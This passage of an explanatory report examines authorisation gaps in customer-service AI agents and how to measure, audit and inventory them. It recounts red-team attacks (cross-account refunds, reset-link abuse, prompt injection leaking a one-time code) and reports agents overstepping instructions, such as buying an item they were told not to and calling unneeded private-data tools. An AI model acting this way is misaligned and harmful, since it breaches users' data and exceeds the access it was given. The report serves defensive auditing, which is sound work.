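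Companies that sell security products often sponsor surveys, and their percentages can be mistaken for measurements. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, announced that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents on their systems and that 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, these figures came from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals that Token Security commissioned.

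Another Cloud Security Alliance survey reported that 47% of organisations had had an incident. The 18-point difference between the Alliance's two surveys suggests that the result depends heavily on who responds and what they count as an incident. Many respondents may not know whether they have had one. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly separate what agents do from what people do, and those organisations can hardly count their agent incidents.

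The surveys are better evidence of what managers believe than of how common the gaps are. Most respondents to the survey in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. Among the security chiefs in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were, roughly 80% still worried about excessive access. Both groups may well be right, but nobody tested an agent to obtain these figures.

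Bug-bounty reports are stronger evidence that gaps exist, but they don't give a rate either. In *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, Kaur (2026) studied reports on the bounty platform HackerOne about software that let users reach other people's data, the same fault as in the shop example but without the AI. These reports cover only organisations that run a public bounty programme and agree to disclose the report. Kaur took the 200 reports with the most votes among those with the relevant labels, and could confirm the flaw in 84. About a quarter of the 84 were reports to HackerOne itself or the US Department of Defense.

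The more basic problem is that hackers who test an agent and find nothing don't submit a report, so submissions can't show what share of agents have gaps. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's attacks could have earned the same $50,000 whether most customer-service agents had gaps or only one in fifty did.

### Choosing the agents and getting permission

To estimate the rate, researchers would need to give a random sample of agents the same test and count gaps by a rule fixed in advance. They would first have to define which agents the study covers. A sensible choice is customer-facing agents in one country that can read or change an individual customer's records. If the study included chatbots that only answer general questions, most of the sample would pass simply because it had no access to such records.

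No public list of such agents exists, and a web crawl misses agents on phone lines, inside apps and behind logins. A better method would be to start from a list of companies, such as a register of licensed banks or phone companies, pick companies at random within each size band, and ask each one to list every agent that fits the definition. The researchers should also check the company's website, app and phone line in case it has forgotten one. Larger companies may have several agents, so the researchers could pick one at random from each company and weight the results accordingly.

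Anyone making an industry estimate would need to draw more names than they intend to test. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 random websites from their list, only 125 had a working chatbot. At that rate, finding 60 working agents would take 96 draws, and more if any companies refused to take part.

The researchers need permission because the test involves trying to reset passwords and move money, which could be illegal without it. Permission also makes the test safer, because the researchers can open two accounts of their own at each company and attack only those, so no real customer's data is at risk. Zhou and colleagues similarly used their own accounts and stopped before an attack would have touched anyone else's data.

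Companies that trust their agents are probably more willing to have them tested, so an estimate based on volunteers is likely to be too low. Suppose researchers approach 100 companies with one agent each, 60 agree, and nine of the 60 agents have gaps. The true share among the 100 could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 40 agents has a gap, to 49%, if all of them do. A larger sample would not remove this bias, and only the power to compel participation would. Researchers can still compare the companies that refused with those that agreed, by size, industry and software platform, and they should publish the refusal rate beside the result.

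### A common test and a rule for counting

The tester signs in to test account A and asks the agent in plain words to show the last order on test account B, change B's email address, and refund B's order to A's balance. The tester then signs out and asks the agent to send B's password reset link to a new address, as the attackers did at Instagram. If an agent lacks one of these functions, the researchers record that and skip the request.

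Each forbidden request needs a control, in which the person entitled to the action makes the same request. Without controls, an agent that was broken during the test would get a perfect score because it would not carry out any of the forbidden requests.

The researchers should also repeat every request a fixed number of times, because a language model can respond differently to the same words. If an agent grants a forbidden request one time in 20, ten attempts have a 40% chance of revealing the gap and fifty attempts have a 92% chance. Where a company allows it, the researchers should also call the agent's tools directly. They should report those results separately so that companies that gave less access can still be compared with the rest.

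An agent would count as having a gap if at least one forbidden request changed account B or revealed its private data, and a second tester confirmed this from the company's records. The agent's own statement would not be enough, since a model can write that it has issued a refund when it has not. An agent with five gaps would count once, and unused privileges and leaked instructions would not count. Kaur confirmed fewer than half of the reports that had the right label, so a study that accepted loose descriptions could double its result.

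### From a count to an estimate

As an invented example, suppose the researchers test 60 randomly chosen agents and find gaps in nine. The observed share is 15%, but another random sample of 60 would probably give a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that includes the true share in about 95 of every 100 such studies.

Kaur uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the usual textbook formula when the sample is small or the share is close to zero or one. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of agents and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

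(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine gaps in 60 agents, the Wilson interval is 17.1% plus or minus 9.0 points, or about 8% to 26%. The textbook formula gives a similar range, 6% to 24%. But if the researchers had found no gaps in the 60 agents, the textbook interval would be 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that every agent in the country was safe. The Wilson interval would be 0% to 6%.

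The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for gaps the test misses. If the test finds 60% of real gaps and raises no false alarms, nine discoveries imply about 15 agents with gaps, and the corrected share is 15% / 0.6 = 25%. Dividing the interval's limits by 0.6 gives a corrected range of roughly 13% to 44%.

If the test also raises false alarms, the correction is:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

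With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimate falls from 25% to 18%. Applying the same formula to the hand-labelled results in *SkillScope* reduces 9.6% to the 4% mentioned earlier.

The researchers would have to measure the detection rate, for example by planting gaps in agents and having testers look for them without knowing where they are. If the testers found 18 of 30 gaps, the rate would be 60%, with a Wilson interval of about 42% to 75%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected share anywhere between 20% and 35%. Planted gaps may also be easier to find than real ones, in which case even the corrected figure would be too low.

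Sixty agents would be enough to tell a rare problem from a common one. The researchers would need nearly 200, before any correction, to estimate a share of 15% to within about five percentage points.

### Who could run the study

Regulators of banks or phone companies are in the best position to draw the sample. They have a list of the companies they license, and they can often require those companies to provide information and cooperate with an inspection. Where their powers extend to testing, they could largely avoid refusals. Their sample would miss most online shops, though, which need no such licence.

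A cyber insurer could require a test of a company's AI agent as a condition of coverage and ask to see how the agent is set up. However, companies that choose to buy cyber insurance and qualify for it may be more careful than others. Claims records would be a poor substitute for testing because they include only losses that somebody noticed.

Platform vendors such as Microsoft and Salesforce have the most technical access. They can list the agents on their own platforms, see which tools each one has and, if their contracts allow it, test copies without disrupting customers. They cannot see agents that companies built elsewhere, and they have a commercial reason not to publish a bad result.

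Academics have the least access. They can use public chat windows, open their own test accounts and examine whatever a company agrees to show them. But they have no product to defend, and other researchers can check their published methods. The most credible arrangement would be for a regulator to choose the companies and require them to take part, and for academics to run the test and publish the results. Vendors could supply the tool lists and logs needed to confirm what each agent did.

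## Why the gaps go unnoticed

Until somebody runs such a study, each company has to find its own authorisation gaps. The alerts, logs and chat tests that security teams normally use are poor at revealing them, and the way companies divide the work makes them even harder to find.

### Nothing breaks

In the shop example, the agent issues Dana's refund with valid credentials and a well-formed tool call, and the payments service reports success. Security teams mostly set alerts for failed logins, malformed requests and refused calls, so the refund triggers none of them. The security company CipherStash describes an agent that sends private data to whoever filed a support ticket, and writes that "nothing malfunctioned". CipherStash has products to sell, but the point holds for any agent whose service account can read every customer's record.

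An alert may even flag the wrong action. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes an agent that made such a deletion while working for a user named Andrew. When Andrew told it to undo the change, the agent replied that it couldn't, because the gym's software blocked users from booking a place or joining a waitlist for someone else. Only the cancellation function lacked that check. Anyone at the gym watching for refused requests would have seen the attempted repair and missed the deletion.

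Discovery then depends on the victims. People who lose an Instagram account notice quickly, but customers see no sign that a stranger has read their order history. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that even after the breach, Meta said it was "unaware" of what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. Gaps that only reveal data probably stay open longest.

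The sign to look for is a mismatch between two records that should agree, such as a refund credited to someone other than the buyer. At Instagram, it would have been a reset link sent to an address that was not on the account. Some mismatches will be innocent, such as when someone returns shoes for a spouse, but a sudden rise in them should be investigated.

### The logs leave out the requester

A company can count such mismatches only if it knows who made each request, but the database log often records just the service account. Cockroach Labs, a database company, points out that when ten agents share one service account, the audit log cannot show which agent touched which data. The log also cannot show which customer made the request. Cockroach Labs says most teams know that sharing an account this way is wrong and do it anyway, but it gives no figures.

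Some systems lose track of who made a request before they log anything. *SudoBench* examines the code of four related open-source runtimes, including OpenClaw, that connect agents to chat channels and tools. Three of them keep no stable identifier for the person sending a message. One of these passes the model a chat number and the sender's first name, which is neither verified nor unique. The fourth, IronClaw, keeps an identifier but drops it before the message reaches the model. OpenClaw's developers intend it as a personal assistant with one trusted owner, so the audit is weak evidence about commercial support platforms. It does show how easily a developer can build a working agent without tracking who is talking to it.

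When two companies are involved, each may hold only part of the evidence. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, and the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy. Neither company would suspect a problem from its own record alone.

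Even a log that identifies the requester can hide an authorisation gap. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives an example in which a finance chief's agent posts executive pay in a Slack channel that junior analysts can read. The log would show the finance chief reading figures they are allowed to see, but the agent didn't check whether the other people in the channel were allowed to see them.

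An auditor can check whether a company's logs show who requested a refund by picking one from last week and tracing it from the database entry back to the person who typed the request. If the trail ends at the service account, nobody can use that log to tell a legitimate refund from an unauthorised one.

### The model's refusals hide the missing check

A model may decline a forbidden request even though nothing else in the system would have stopped it. A tester who sees the refusal can easily conclude that a check exists.

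A 2026 experiment by a developer who publishes as fissible shows how this happens. The developer maintains Verdict, an add-on that checks AI tool calls in applications built with Laravel, a web framework. For the experiment, fissible built a small fake shop, gave an agent tools to look up and cancel orders, and then simply asked it to cancel a stranger's order and to look one up. Fissible tested both requests on three models, with and without an ownership check in the tools.

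Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* reports that, without the check, the frontier model refused every cancellation and completed every lookup. According to the title of the developer's own write-up, Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, read another customer's order in 100 of 100 attempts without the check and in none with it. A smaller open-weights model leaked the order less consistently. With the check, none of the three models leaked anything, and customers could still ask about their own orders. Pixelworx gives no run counts for the cancellations or for the other two models' results.

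A security team that tested this shop by asking the agent to cancel strangers' orders would have recorded a perfect score, even though the system had no ownership check. Pixelworx suggests that the model refused because cancelling looked dangerous, whereas a lookup "doesn't look like anything worth refusing". If so, models are least likely to refuse requests such as lookups, which victims are also least likely to notice.

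The ownership check in fissible's demonstration shop for Verdict works differently. When a customer called Alice asks about an order belonging to Bruno, the software searches only Alice's orders, finds nothing, denies the call and records the denial. It tells the model only that the action was not authorised, and asking again repeats the same search. According to the shop's documentation, a refusal "measures the model's alignment", while Verdict's denial is fixed policy.

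The developer wrote the mock shop, the attacks and the check, and has an interest in showing that the check is needed. The tools lacked a check because the developer had left it out, so the result doesn't measure how many real shops have made the same mistake. In a real shop, an older system behind the agent might have rejected the lookup. The hundred attempts give a narrow Wilson interval, 96% to 100%, but it applies only to Sonnet 5 in that shop with those requests. Sonnet 5 might behave differently under a real company's instructions.

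Pixelworx also goes too far in concluding that better training "didn't even shrink" the gap. Three models are too few to show that, and the smaller model may have leaked less because it was worse at using the tools. The absence of leaks with the check in place is less surprising than it sounds, because a search limited to Alice's orders can't return Bruno's, whichever model runs it. The result shows that the developer had connected the check properly.

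*SudoBench* provides broader evidence that refusals are a poor guide to whether a system checks authorisation. It tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests, one authorised and one forbidden. When the models received no information about authorisation, they carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and failed to carry out nearly 40% of the authorised requests. Since the two requests in each pair then looked identical to the model, it must have failed to carry out roughly as many of the forbidden ones. A tester who sent only forbidden requests would therefore have seen about four in ten fail, even though nothing in the system checked authorisation. When models gave a reason for not carrying out an authorised request, the most common was that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, which has nothing to do with who was asking.

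Refusals also depend on wording. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test in which the model Mistral Large read text where an attacker asked for a dangerous action. The model attempted the action in 3% of trials when the attacker asked crudely and in 46% when the attacker presented it as a necessary step in the user's task. A team that tried only crude attacks would have thought the agent nearly safe.

The choice of model makes a large difference too. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, while the 15 flagships did so 19% of the time. Both groups contained models that did far worse than the average flagship, so price is an unreliable guide. But a company that tests its agent with one model and later switches to another to save money could lose a protection it didn't know it was relying on. The same could happen if customers complain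 about wrongful refusals and the company makes the agent less likely to refuse.

A refusal in the chat with no denied tool call behind it is a sign of a masked gap. If the model never made the call, the authorisation check was not tested. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of identity and authorisation in public agent frameworks, avoids this problem. It assumes that the attacker controls everything the model outputs, then examines whether the surrounding software limits the damage. A team can test its own agent the same way by sending the forbidden tool call itself.

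### Everyone relies on someone else's check

At least four parties may help build and run a customer-service agent. One company trains the model, another supplies the platform or framework, an integrator connects the agent to the customer database, and the deploying company makes it available to the public. Each can reasonably believe that another party is responsible for authorisation.

The model's maker cannot know who owns order 5302. Framework developers leave authorisation to the integrator, as Mellafe Zuvic found in an audit of the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call is authorised before running it. Stripe's toolkit passes on the amount, customer and payment that the model supplies, within any limits the developer has set on the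 access key. Stripe's servers may add checks that an audit of public code cannot detect. Mellafe Zuvic describes these as documented design choices and reports no vulnerability in any of the three, which is fair, because a framework's developers have no general way to know a shop's refund rules.

That leaves the integrator, who may start from sample code. *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API* (Van Johnson, 2026) illustrates a new approval feature with a refund tool. The tool takes an order number from the model and refunds that order once a member of staff approves. The sample never checks that the order belongs to the person asking. The article is about approvals, and a short example has to leave things out. But a developer who copied this one would have a refund tool that looked well protected and would still refund anyone's order if the reviewer didn't check whose it was.

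Developers can add the comparison to each tool, but fissible warns that someone may forget it in the next tool they write, and recommends routing every protected action through one shared check. This advice suits fissible, which makes such a check, but the gym's software shows the problem well, because two of its functions are guarded and somebody missed a third.

The deploying company may divide the work again among its own teams. The support team judges whether the agent answers well, the identity team tests the login page, and the security team tries prompt injection. Each could report success without anyone having followed a request from the chat window to the changed account. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Meta's statement that its tool worked while "a separate code path" failed is consistent with it, but Meta has not described how it tested the tool. Ayoub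 and De Ceukelaire, who broke into an account through an automated phone line, took their success as a sign that such lines get less security attention than other channels.

An auditor can easily detect divided responsibility by asking each party which software would refuse Dana's refund and whether they can show a record of it refusing one. If the integrator says the check is the platform's job, and the platform's documentation lists it as the integrator's, nobody has built it.

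### Reports that change nothing

Outsiders sometimes find gaps that a company's own teams have missed, but the company may not act on the report. Bug-bounty programmes commonly close a report as "informative" when they accept that the behaviour is real but see no serious harm in it. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire got a chatbot to email a chat transcript containing a phishing message from the company's support address. They expect most security teams to treat this as informative.

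The researchers found that many of the email systems open to the transcript trick also accepted forged sender addresses, which could let an attacker act on a victim's account. A security team that judged the trick on its own would have seen a nuisance and missed that it was part of a much more serious attack. The assessment can also go out of date, because a harmless flaw in an agent that only answers questions may become dangerous when the company gives the agent a refund tool.

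Maintainers sometimes have a better reason for not fixing a problem. *SudoBench* reports that OpenClaw's maintainers closed an issue about the missing sender information as "not planned". Their security policy covers an assistant with one trusted operator, so there is nobody else to confuse the operator with. The gap becomes dangerous when somebody connects the same software to a group chat or a customer inbox, where the operator is no longer the only sender.

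Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe a report that Google's Chrome programme marked "Won't Fix". Hidden text in an email made the browser's AI assistant copy a one-time code into a reply that went to the attacker. The assistant was working for the mailbox's rightful owner, so this was prompt injection rather than an authorisation gap. There is little published evidence of companies dismissing reports of authorisation gaps, partly because companies seldom publish the reports they reject. A company can look for such dismissals by rereading its closed reports about an agent whenever the agent gains a new tool.

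Flaws that companies fix may leave no public trace. But when shops run their own copies of a program, they have to install repairs themselves, so the developers need to announce them. In 2026, for example, GitHub Security Lab published an advisory, with a timeline, explaining exactly what was wrong with the shop software Spree. A function meant to protect orders gave anyone access to an order with no customer account attached, which exposed the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who had checked out as guests.

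A vendor can fix a flaw in a hosted service without customers installing anything, so they may never learn of it. ServiceNow and Google did obtain public catalogue entries for their flaws, but nobody seems to have counted how many hosted fixes go unrecorded. Customers can ask the vendor in writing which authorisation flaws it has fixed in the past year, including those without a catalogue entry. They can also keep their old tests and rerun them. If a forbidden request that worked last month now fails, and nobody on the customer's side has changed anything, the vendor has probably fixed something.

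### Are these just ordinary access-control bugs?

Online shops have long had flaws that show people other customers' orders, so a sceptic could argue that existing security reviews would catch the problem. Rapid7 (2022), for example, described a flaw at Primary Arms, an American firearms retailer, that let a signed-in customer see other people's purchases by entering a web address with a known or guessed order number. Dana's refund request relies on the same mistake.

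The repair is also often ordinary. In a tutorial on building AI applications with Laravel, Raftopoulos stops an agent from leaking orders by restricting its lookup tool to the signed-in customer, as a competent developer would for a web page. Reviewers don't need a new category for the flaw either. *Laravel Auditor Audits Your App With Your Own AI Agent* (Redmond, 2026) describes 75 general rules for checking web applications, including "missing authorization boundary".

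The claim that existing reviews would catch the gaps is weaker. A Rapid7 tester came across Primary Arms' flaw on its live website while shopping there. If Meta's account is right, an ordinary review of the function that sent reset links should have found the missing comparison, so either nobody reviewed the function or the reviewers missed the problem.

Agents also make the usual review harder. At Primary Arms, a tester could change the order number in the web address and see at once whether the site returned the order. An agent may refuse a request one day and grant the same request the next, or grant it only when the customer sounds plausible.

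The service account causes another difficulty. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy in terms of a set *R* of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone who may have access and a resource they may access. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may, and does. A conventional review of that database would ask whether the account connecting to it has permission, and would correctly find that it has. The reviewer also has to ask about the employee, whom the database may never have heard of. (The definition assumes that the user has logged in, so it doesn't cover a case like Instagram's, where the system had yet to establish who the requester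 was.)

Giving an agent access to a function can also make an old review obsolete, even if the code hasn't changed. A function that refunds any order may be acceptable while only trained support staff can use it, because they are expected to check who is calling. Once a company gives that function to an agent, anyone who can open the chat window can ask the agent to use it. An auditor can spot the risk by checking whether the agent gained access after the last review of who may use the function.

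## Listing the agents and their privileges

A security team can't audit an agent it doesn't know about, so an audit starts with a list of agents. The list should include every program in which a language model can output tool calls, whether the company built the program, bought it, or received it as a feature of software it already used. For example, ServiceNow's platform came with an agent that could create administrators.

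### Where to look

The team can begin with the company's identity provider, the system that manages logins for staff and programs. It lists registered programs and the OAuth grants that users and administrators have given them. A program might be an agent if it has an AI vendor's name, or if it is unfamiliar and has permission to read mail, files or customer records.

The identity provider won't show an agent that connects with a fixed key from another service. It also won't show an agent that uses an employee's own login, because the agent's activity looks like the employee's. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving agents personal or company logins as common, and agents running on employees' own computers as hard to keep in a central list.

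Agent platforms such as Copilot Studio and Agentforce have admin consoles that list the agents people have built there. A console may be the only place to find an agent that a support manager built without writing code, but it won't show agents from other platforms.

Cloud and network logs can reveal agents that nobody registered. The team searches for traffic to model providers' addresses and for model charges on the cloud bill, then traces each to the program responsible. Much of the traffic will come from employees using ordinary chatbots. The company's network logs won't show a vendor-hosted agent's calls to its model, because those calls come from the vendor's servers. But the agent still has to reach the company's data, and the logs of the order database and the payments service should show those connections.

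The team searches the code repositories for model providers' libraries, agent frameworks such as LangChain, and settings files that name MCP servers. Code is the best source for what an agent can do, because it contains the tool descriptions and often shows which credentials the agent uses. The repositories also contain abandoned experiments, so the team has to confirm that each agent is running. Agents built without code, and most bought ones, won't appear in the repositories.

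Purchasing records list the agents the company bought and include the contracts that name who is responsible for what. They leave out free trials, agents built in-house and AI features that a vendor added to a product the company already paid for. Someone should also use the company's website, app and phone line as a customer would, and ask the support staff which jobs they no longer do themselves.

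The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many agents are still missing. Suppose the admin consoles list 20 agents and the logs show 15, with 12 appearing in both, so the team knows of 23. The logs include 12 of the 20 agents in the consoles, or 60%. If they also include 60% of all the company's agents, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total, and two are missing. This assumes that an agent absent from one source is no more likely to be absent from the other. In practice it often is more likely, since a vendor's chatbot may be in neither, so the real total is probably higher.

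### What the agent registries cover

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer a registry, a central catalogue of a company's agents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August. A registry is a quick way to start the list, but each of the three adds only some agents automatically.

| Registry | Added automatically | Added by hand |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Agent Registry | Agents on two AWS services, AgentCore runtime and AgentCore gateways, anywhere in the organisation | Agents running elsewhere |
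| Google Cloud Agent Registry | Agents on supported Google services in the registry's own project | Agents in other projects, on unsupported services, on the company's own servers or in other clouds |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Microsoft's own agents and those built in Copilot Studio | Some custom agents, including older ones |

Google Cloud lets a company keep its registry in one central project while its agents run in others, but someone must manually register any agent outside the registry's own project. A company could therefore see a short list in its central registry and wrongly conclude that it has few agents.

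Microsoft has two consoles that an auditor could easily confuse. According to Microsoft, the admin centre for Entra, its identity provider, shows only agents that have an Entra agent identity, while Agent 365 has the full inventory, including agents without one and agents from other companies. An auditor who checks only Entra could miss agents, because many were built before these identities existed. Microsoft has published instructions for moving those agents to the new identities. Agent 365 can also omit agents. Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* describes automatic registration for Microsoft-built and Copilot Studio agents. Developers of custom agents have to register a "blueprint", the template for an agent's identity, and some older blueprints may not appear until they do.

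A registry entry also contains less information than an auditor needs. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* says an entry has a name, an optional description, a version, a type and details that depend on the type. For an MCP server, the details include every tool's inputs and outputs, which is useful. In the workflow that AWS recommends, the people who built the agent write the entry and a curator approves it. AWS checks the format, but a correctly formatted entry can still leave out a tool or describe one wrongly. The standard fields don't cover who can talk to the agent or whose data its credentials can reach, though a company can add its own fields for this.

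### A record for each agent

The team should keep the same nine facts about every agent. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the shop's support agent.

| Field | What to record | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who can switch the agent off | Head of customer support |
| Channels | Every way of reaching it | Web chat, and a phone line since June |
| Who can talk to it | The least trusted person on each channel | Signed-in customers in the chat, anyone on the phone |
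| Tools | Every function it can call, with the arguments | Look up order, change delivery address, issue refund |
| Credentials | Each account or key, who else uses it, and when it expires | One service account for payments, shared with the returns website, no expiry |
| Data reachable | Everything the credentials can open | Every customer's orders, names and addresses |
| Irreversible actions | Anything the company cannot undo | Refunds to a bank card, disclosure of an address |
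| Vendor | Who supplies the model, the platform and the integration | Three companies |
| Last change | The date, what changed, and the date of the last security review | Refund tool added 3 November, last review in May |

The shop's agent needs attention even before anyone tests it, because it gained a refund tool after its last review and people can reach it by phone without signing in.

People fill in "Data reachable" wrongly more often than any other field, because they tend to copy it from the tool descriptions. A tool called "look up order" may be able to open more than the one order its name suggests. To find out, the team should connect to a test copy of the database with the agent's own credentials and try to read other customers' records. Disclosures belong under irreversible actions, even for an agent that can only read, because the company can't take back an address once a stranger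 has seen it.

Official guidance is most useful for the credentials field. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also recommends short-lived, narrowly limited credentials over permanent keys, which work for anyone who gets hold of them. The shop's shared account, which never expires, meets none of these recommendations.

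There is no finished NIST standard to audit against. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offers a summary of the responses but is still inviting comments, and a draft project description is yet to come. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the February paper had "AI".)

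### Granted, needed and used

Once the record is complete, the team can measure each agent's excess privilege, which requires three lists of permissions. The first contains the permissions the company has granted, which the team can export from the systems the agent connects to. The second contains those the agent needs. The team compiles it by listing every task the agent is supposed to do and tracing which functions and data each task needs. The third contains those the agent has used, according to the logs.

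The share of excess privilege is:

excess = (permissions granted − granted permissions that are needed) / permissions granted

Suppose the shop has granted its agent 40 permissions. The agent needs nine of them, and last quarter it used seven of those nine.

| | Needed | Not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used last quarter | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Not used | 2 | 31 | 33 |
| Total | 9 | 31 | 40 |

The excess is 31 out of 40 permissions, or 77.5%. A team that looked only at the logs would count 33 unused permissions, or 82.5%. Removing all 33 would break two tasks that the agent is supposed to do but didn't need to do last quarter. These might be refunding every buyer of a product after a safety recall and cancelling the gift subscriptions that the shop sells only in December.

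Relying on the logs can also leave dangerous permissions in place, because an agent may use access that it doesn't need. If the agent had needed only five of the seven permissions it used, the excess would still be 31, but two of those 31 would have looked necessary in the logs.

The list of needed permissions is therefore the important one, and it takes the most work. It is feasible for a support agent with a fixed set of jobs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is much harder for a general assistant, which works out what to do during each conversation, so nobody may know in advance which data it will need. Leaving the choice to users isn't dependable either. In the paper's study of 205 people, participants often granted an imagined assistant too much access or too little.

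### What the permission analysers can show

The large cloud platforms have tools that compare granted permissions with used ones. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes one that lists roles, keys, passwords and permissions that have been unused for a chosen period. The same product can also start from a sensitive resource and list the roles and users in the company that could reach it. This is a good way to find a forgotten agent, provided the analyser supports that type of resource.

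The usage data behind such findings has large gaps. AWS keeps at least 400 days of data on which services an account has tried to contact, but this data covers individual actions only for management tasks, such as creating or deleting a resource. It excludes "data plane" events, which include reading and writing database records, nearly all of a support agent's work. The analyser might show that the shop's agent contacted the database service last week, but not whether it read one order or all of them. The service data also counts refused attempts, so a service can appear to be in use even if every attempt was refused. AWS recommends using its CloudTrail logs to check whether a call succeeded.

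AWS's data on individual actions also leaves out PassRole, the permission to assign a role to another service, which can then act with that role's permissions. The reports omit access granted by a rule attached to the resource rather than to the agent's own account.

Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a similar tool, which compares the permissions an account holds with those it used in the past 90 days. The shop's December subscriptions would fall outside that window for most of the year. Google tries to allow for this with a machine-learning model that predicts which unused permissions an account will need later, based on which permissions other accounts use together, but it warns that it can't guarantee its recommendations will never remove access somebody needs. The tool doesn't cover permissions granted under a condition, such as an expiry date, or some other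 kinds of access control, including the separate permission system of Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their software.

Both companies' tools are also limited to analysing permissions in the cloud platform, whereas the shop's refund rules are in its own software. An analyser might report that the agent is allowed to contact the payments service and did so yesterday, but it can't report that the service will refund any order the agent names. To find that out, the team has to read the service's code or ask the people who maintain it.

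### One broad permission can matter more than thirty narrow ones

Every permission counts equally in the 77.5% figure. Suppose that 30 of the shop's 31 excess permissions let the agent read information such as delivery timetables and store opening hours, and the last one lets it act as any other service account in the company. If the team removes the 30 harmless ones, the agent has ten permissions, nine of which it needs. The excess falls from 77.5% to 10%, but the agent is almost as dangerous as before.

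According to Google's documentation, an agent with that permission on a service account in a second project gains the account's permissions, which may include acting as an account in a third. Google Cloud lists these cross-project permissions in a separate report and rates every finding in that report low severity, so a team that starts with the most severe findings would reach them last. By contrast, Google gives high severity to its broad "basic" roles (Owner, Editor and Viewer) when an account has more access through them than it uses. Google Cloud also won't recommend removing a cross-project permission that the agent has been using.

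The percentage also depends on how finely a platform divides its permissions, since one platform may have a single "manage orders" permission where another has twelve. The percentage is useful for tracking one agent on one platform over time, but not for comparing agents on different platforms.

The team does better to review permissions in order of the harm each could do, starting with the worst. To rank them, it notes how many people's data or money each one reaches and whether the company could reverse the actions it allows.

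The nine needed permissions belong in that ranking too. One of them lets the agent refund any order, so even an agent with an excess of 0% could send Dana the refund for customer 274's order. The clean-up does shorten the list of permissions that need a check on every call.

### Models use spare privilege without being attacked

Experiments from 2026 show that unnecessary permissions can do harm even when no attacker has taken control of the agent. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models ordinary requests in eight areas, including banking, health care and online shopping. Each area had six tools that gave access to private data, and two annotators identified the smallest set of tools needed for each request. For example, a customer's request for an account balance needs one tool call, but a model may also fetch the customer's transactions and card details.

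All seven models called more tools than necessary across the 720 test cases, by about 0.7 calls per case. The worst, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, called 2.39 times as many tools as the task needed. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, at 1.18, but it also left out more of the needed tools than any other model.

The wording of the request mattered most. The models called almost exactly the tools they needed when the researchers worded a request precisely, but 2.7 times as many when the wording was vague. This is a problem in customer service, where people often write things like "something's wrong with my order".

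Zhang and colleagues explain the behaviour with a simple model of costs. Let *c*₋ be the cost of leaving out a tool that the task needs, and *c*₊ the cost of calling one that it doesn't. An agent that minimises its expected cost should call a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it exceeds

*c*₊ / (*c*₋ + *c*₊).

If omitting a needed call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the threshold for calling a tool is a 10% chance that it is needed, so the agent will call tools that are 90% likely to be unnecessary. A vague request makes more tools seem slightly relevant, so more of them pass the threshold. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers offer it as an interpretation and did not test whether models work this way internally.

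They also tried giving the models a list of permitted tools. When the list contained only the necessary tools, the excess disappeared and the models still called nearly all the tools they needed. When the researchers added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. The shop's agent is therefore likely to use some of its spare permissions, which will make them look needed in the logs.

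OverAct's standard is strict, because it counts a call as extra if the literal words of the request didn't require it. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls judged 71% unwanted and 12% wanted, and had no preference about the rest. The benchmark also uses small sets of invented tools, so its results can't show how much excess access there is in real companies.

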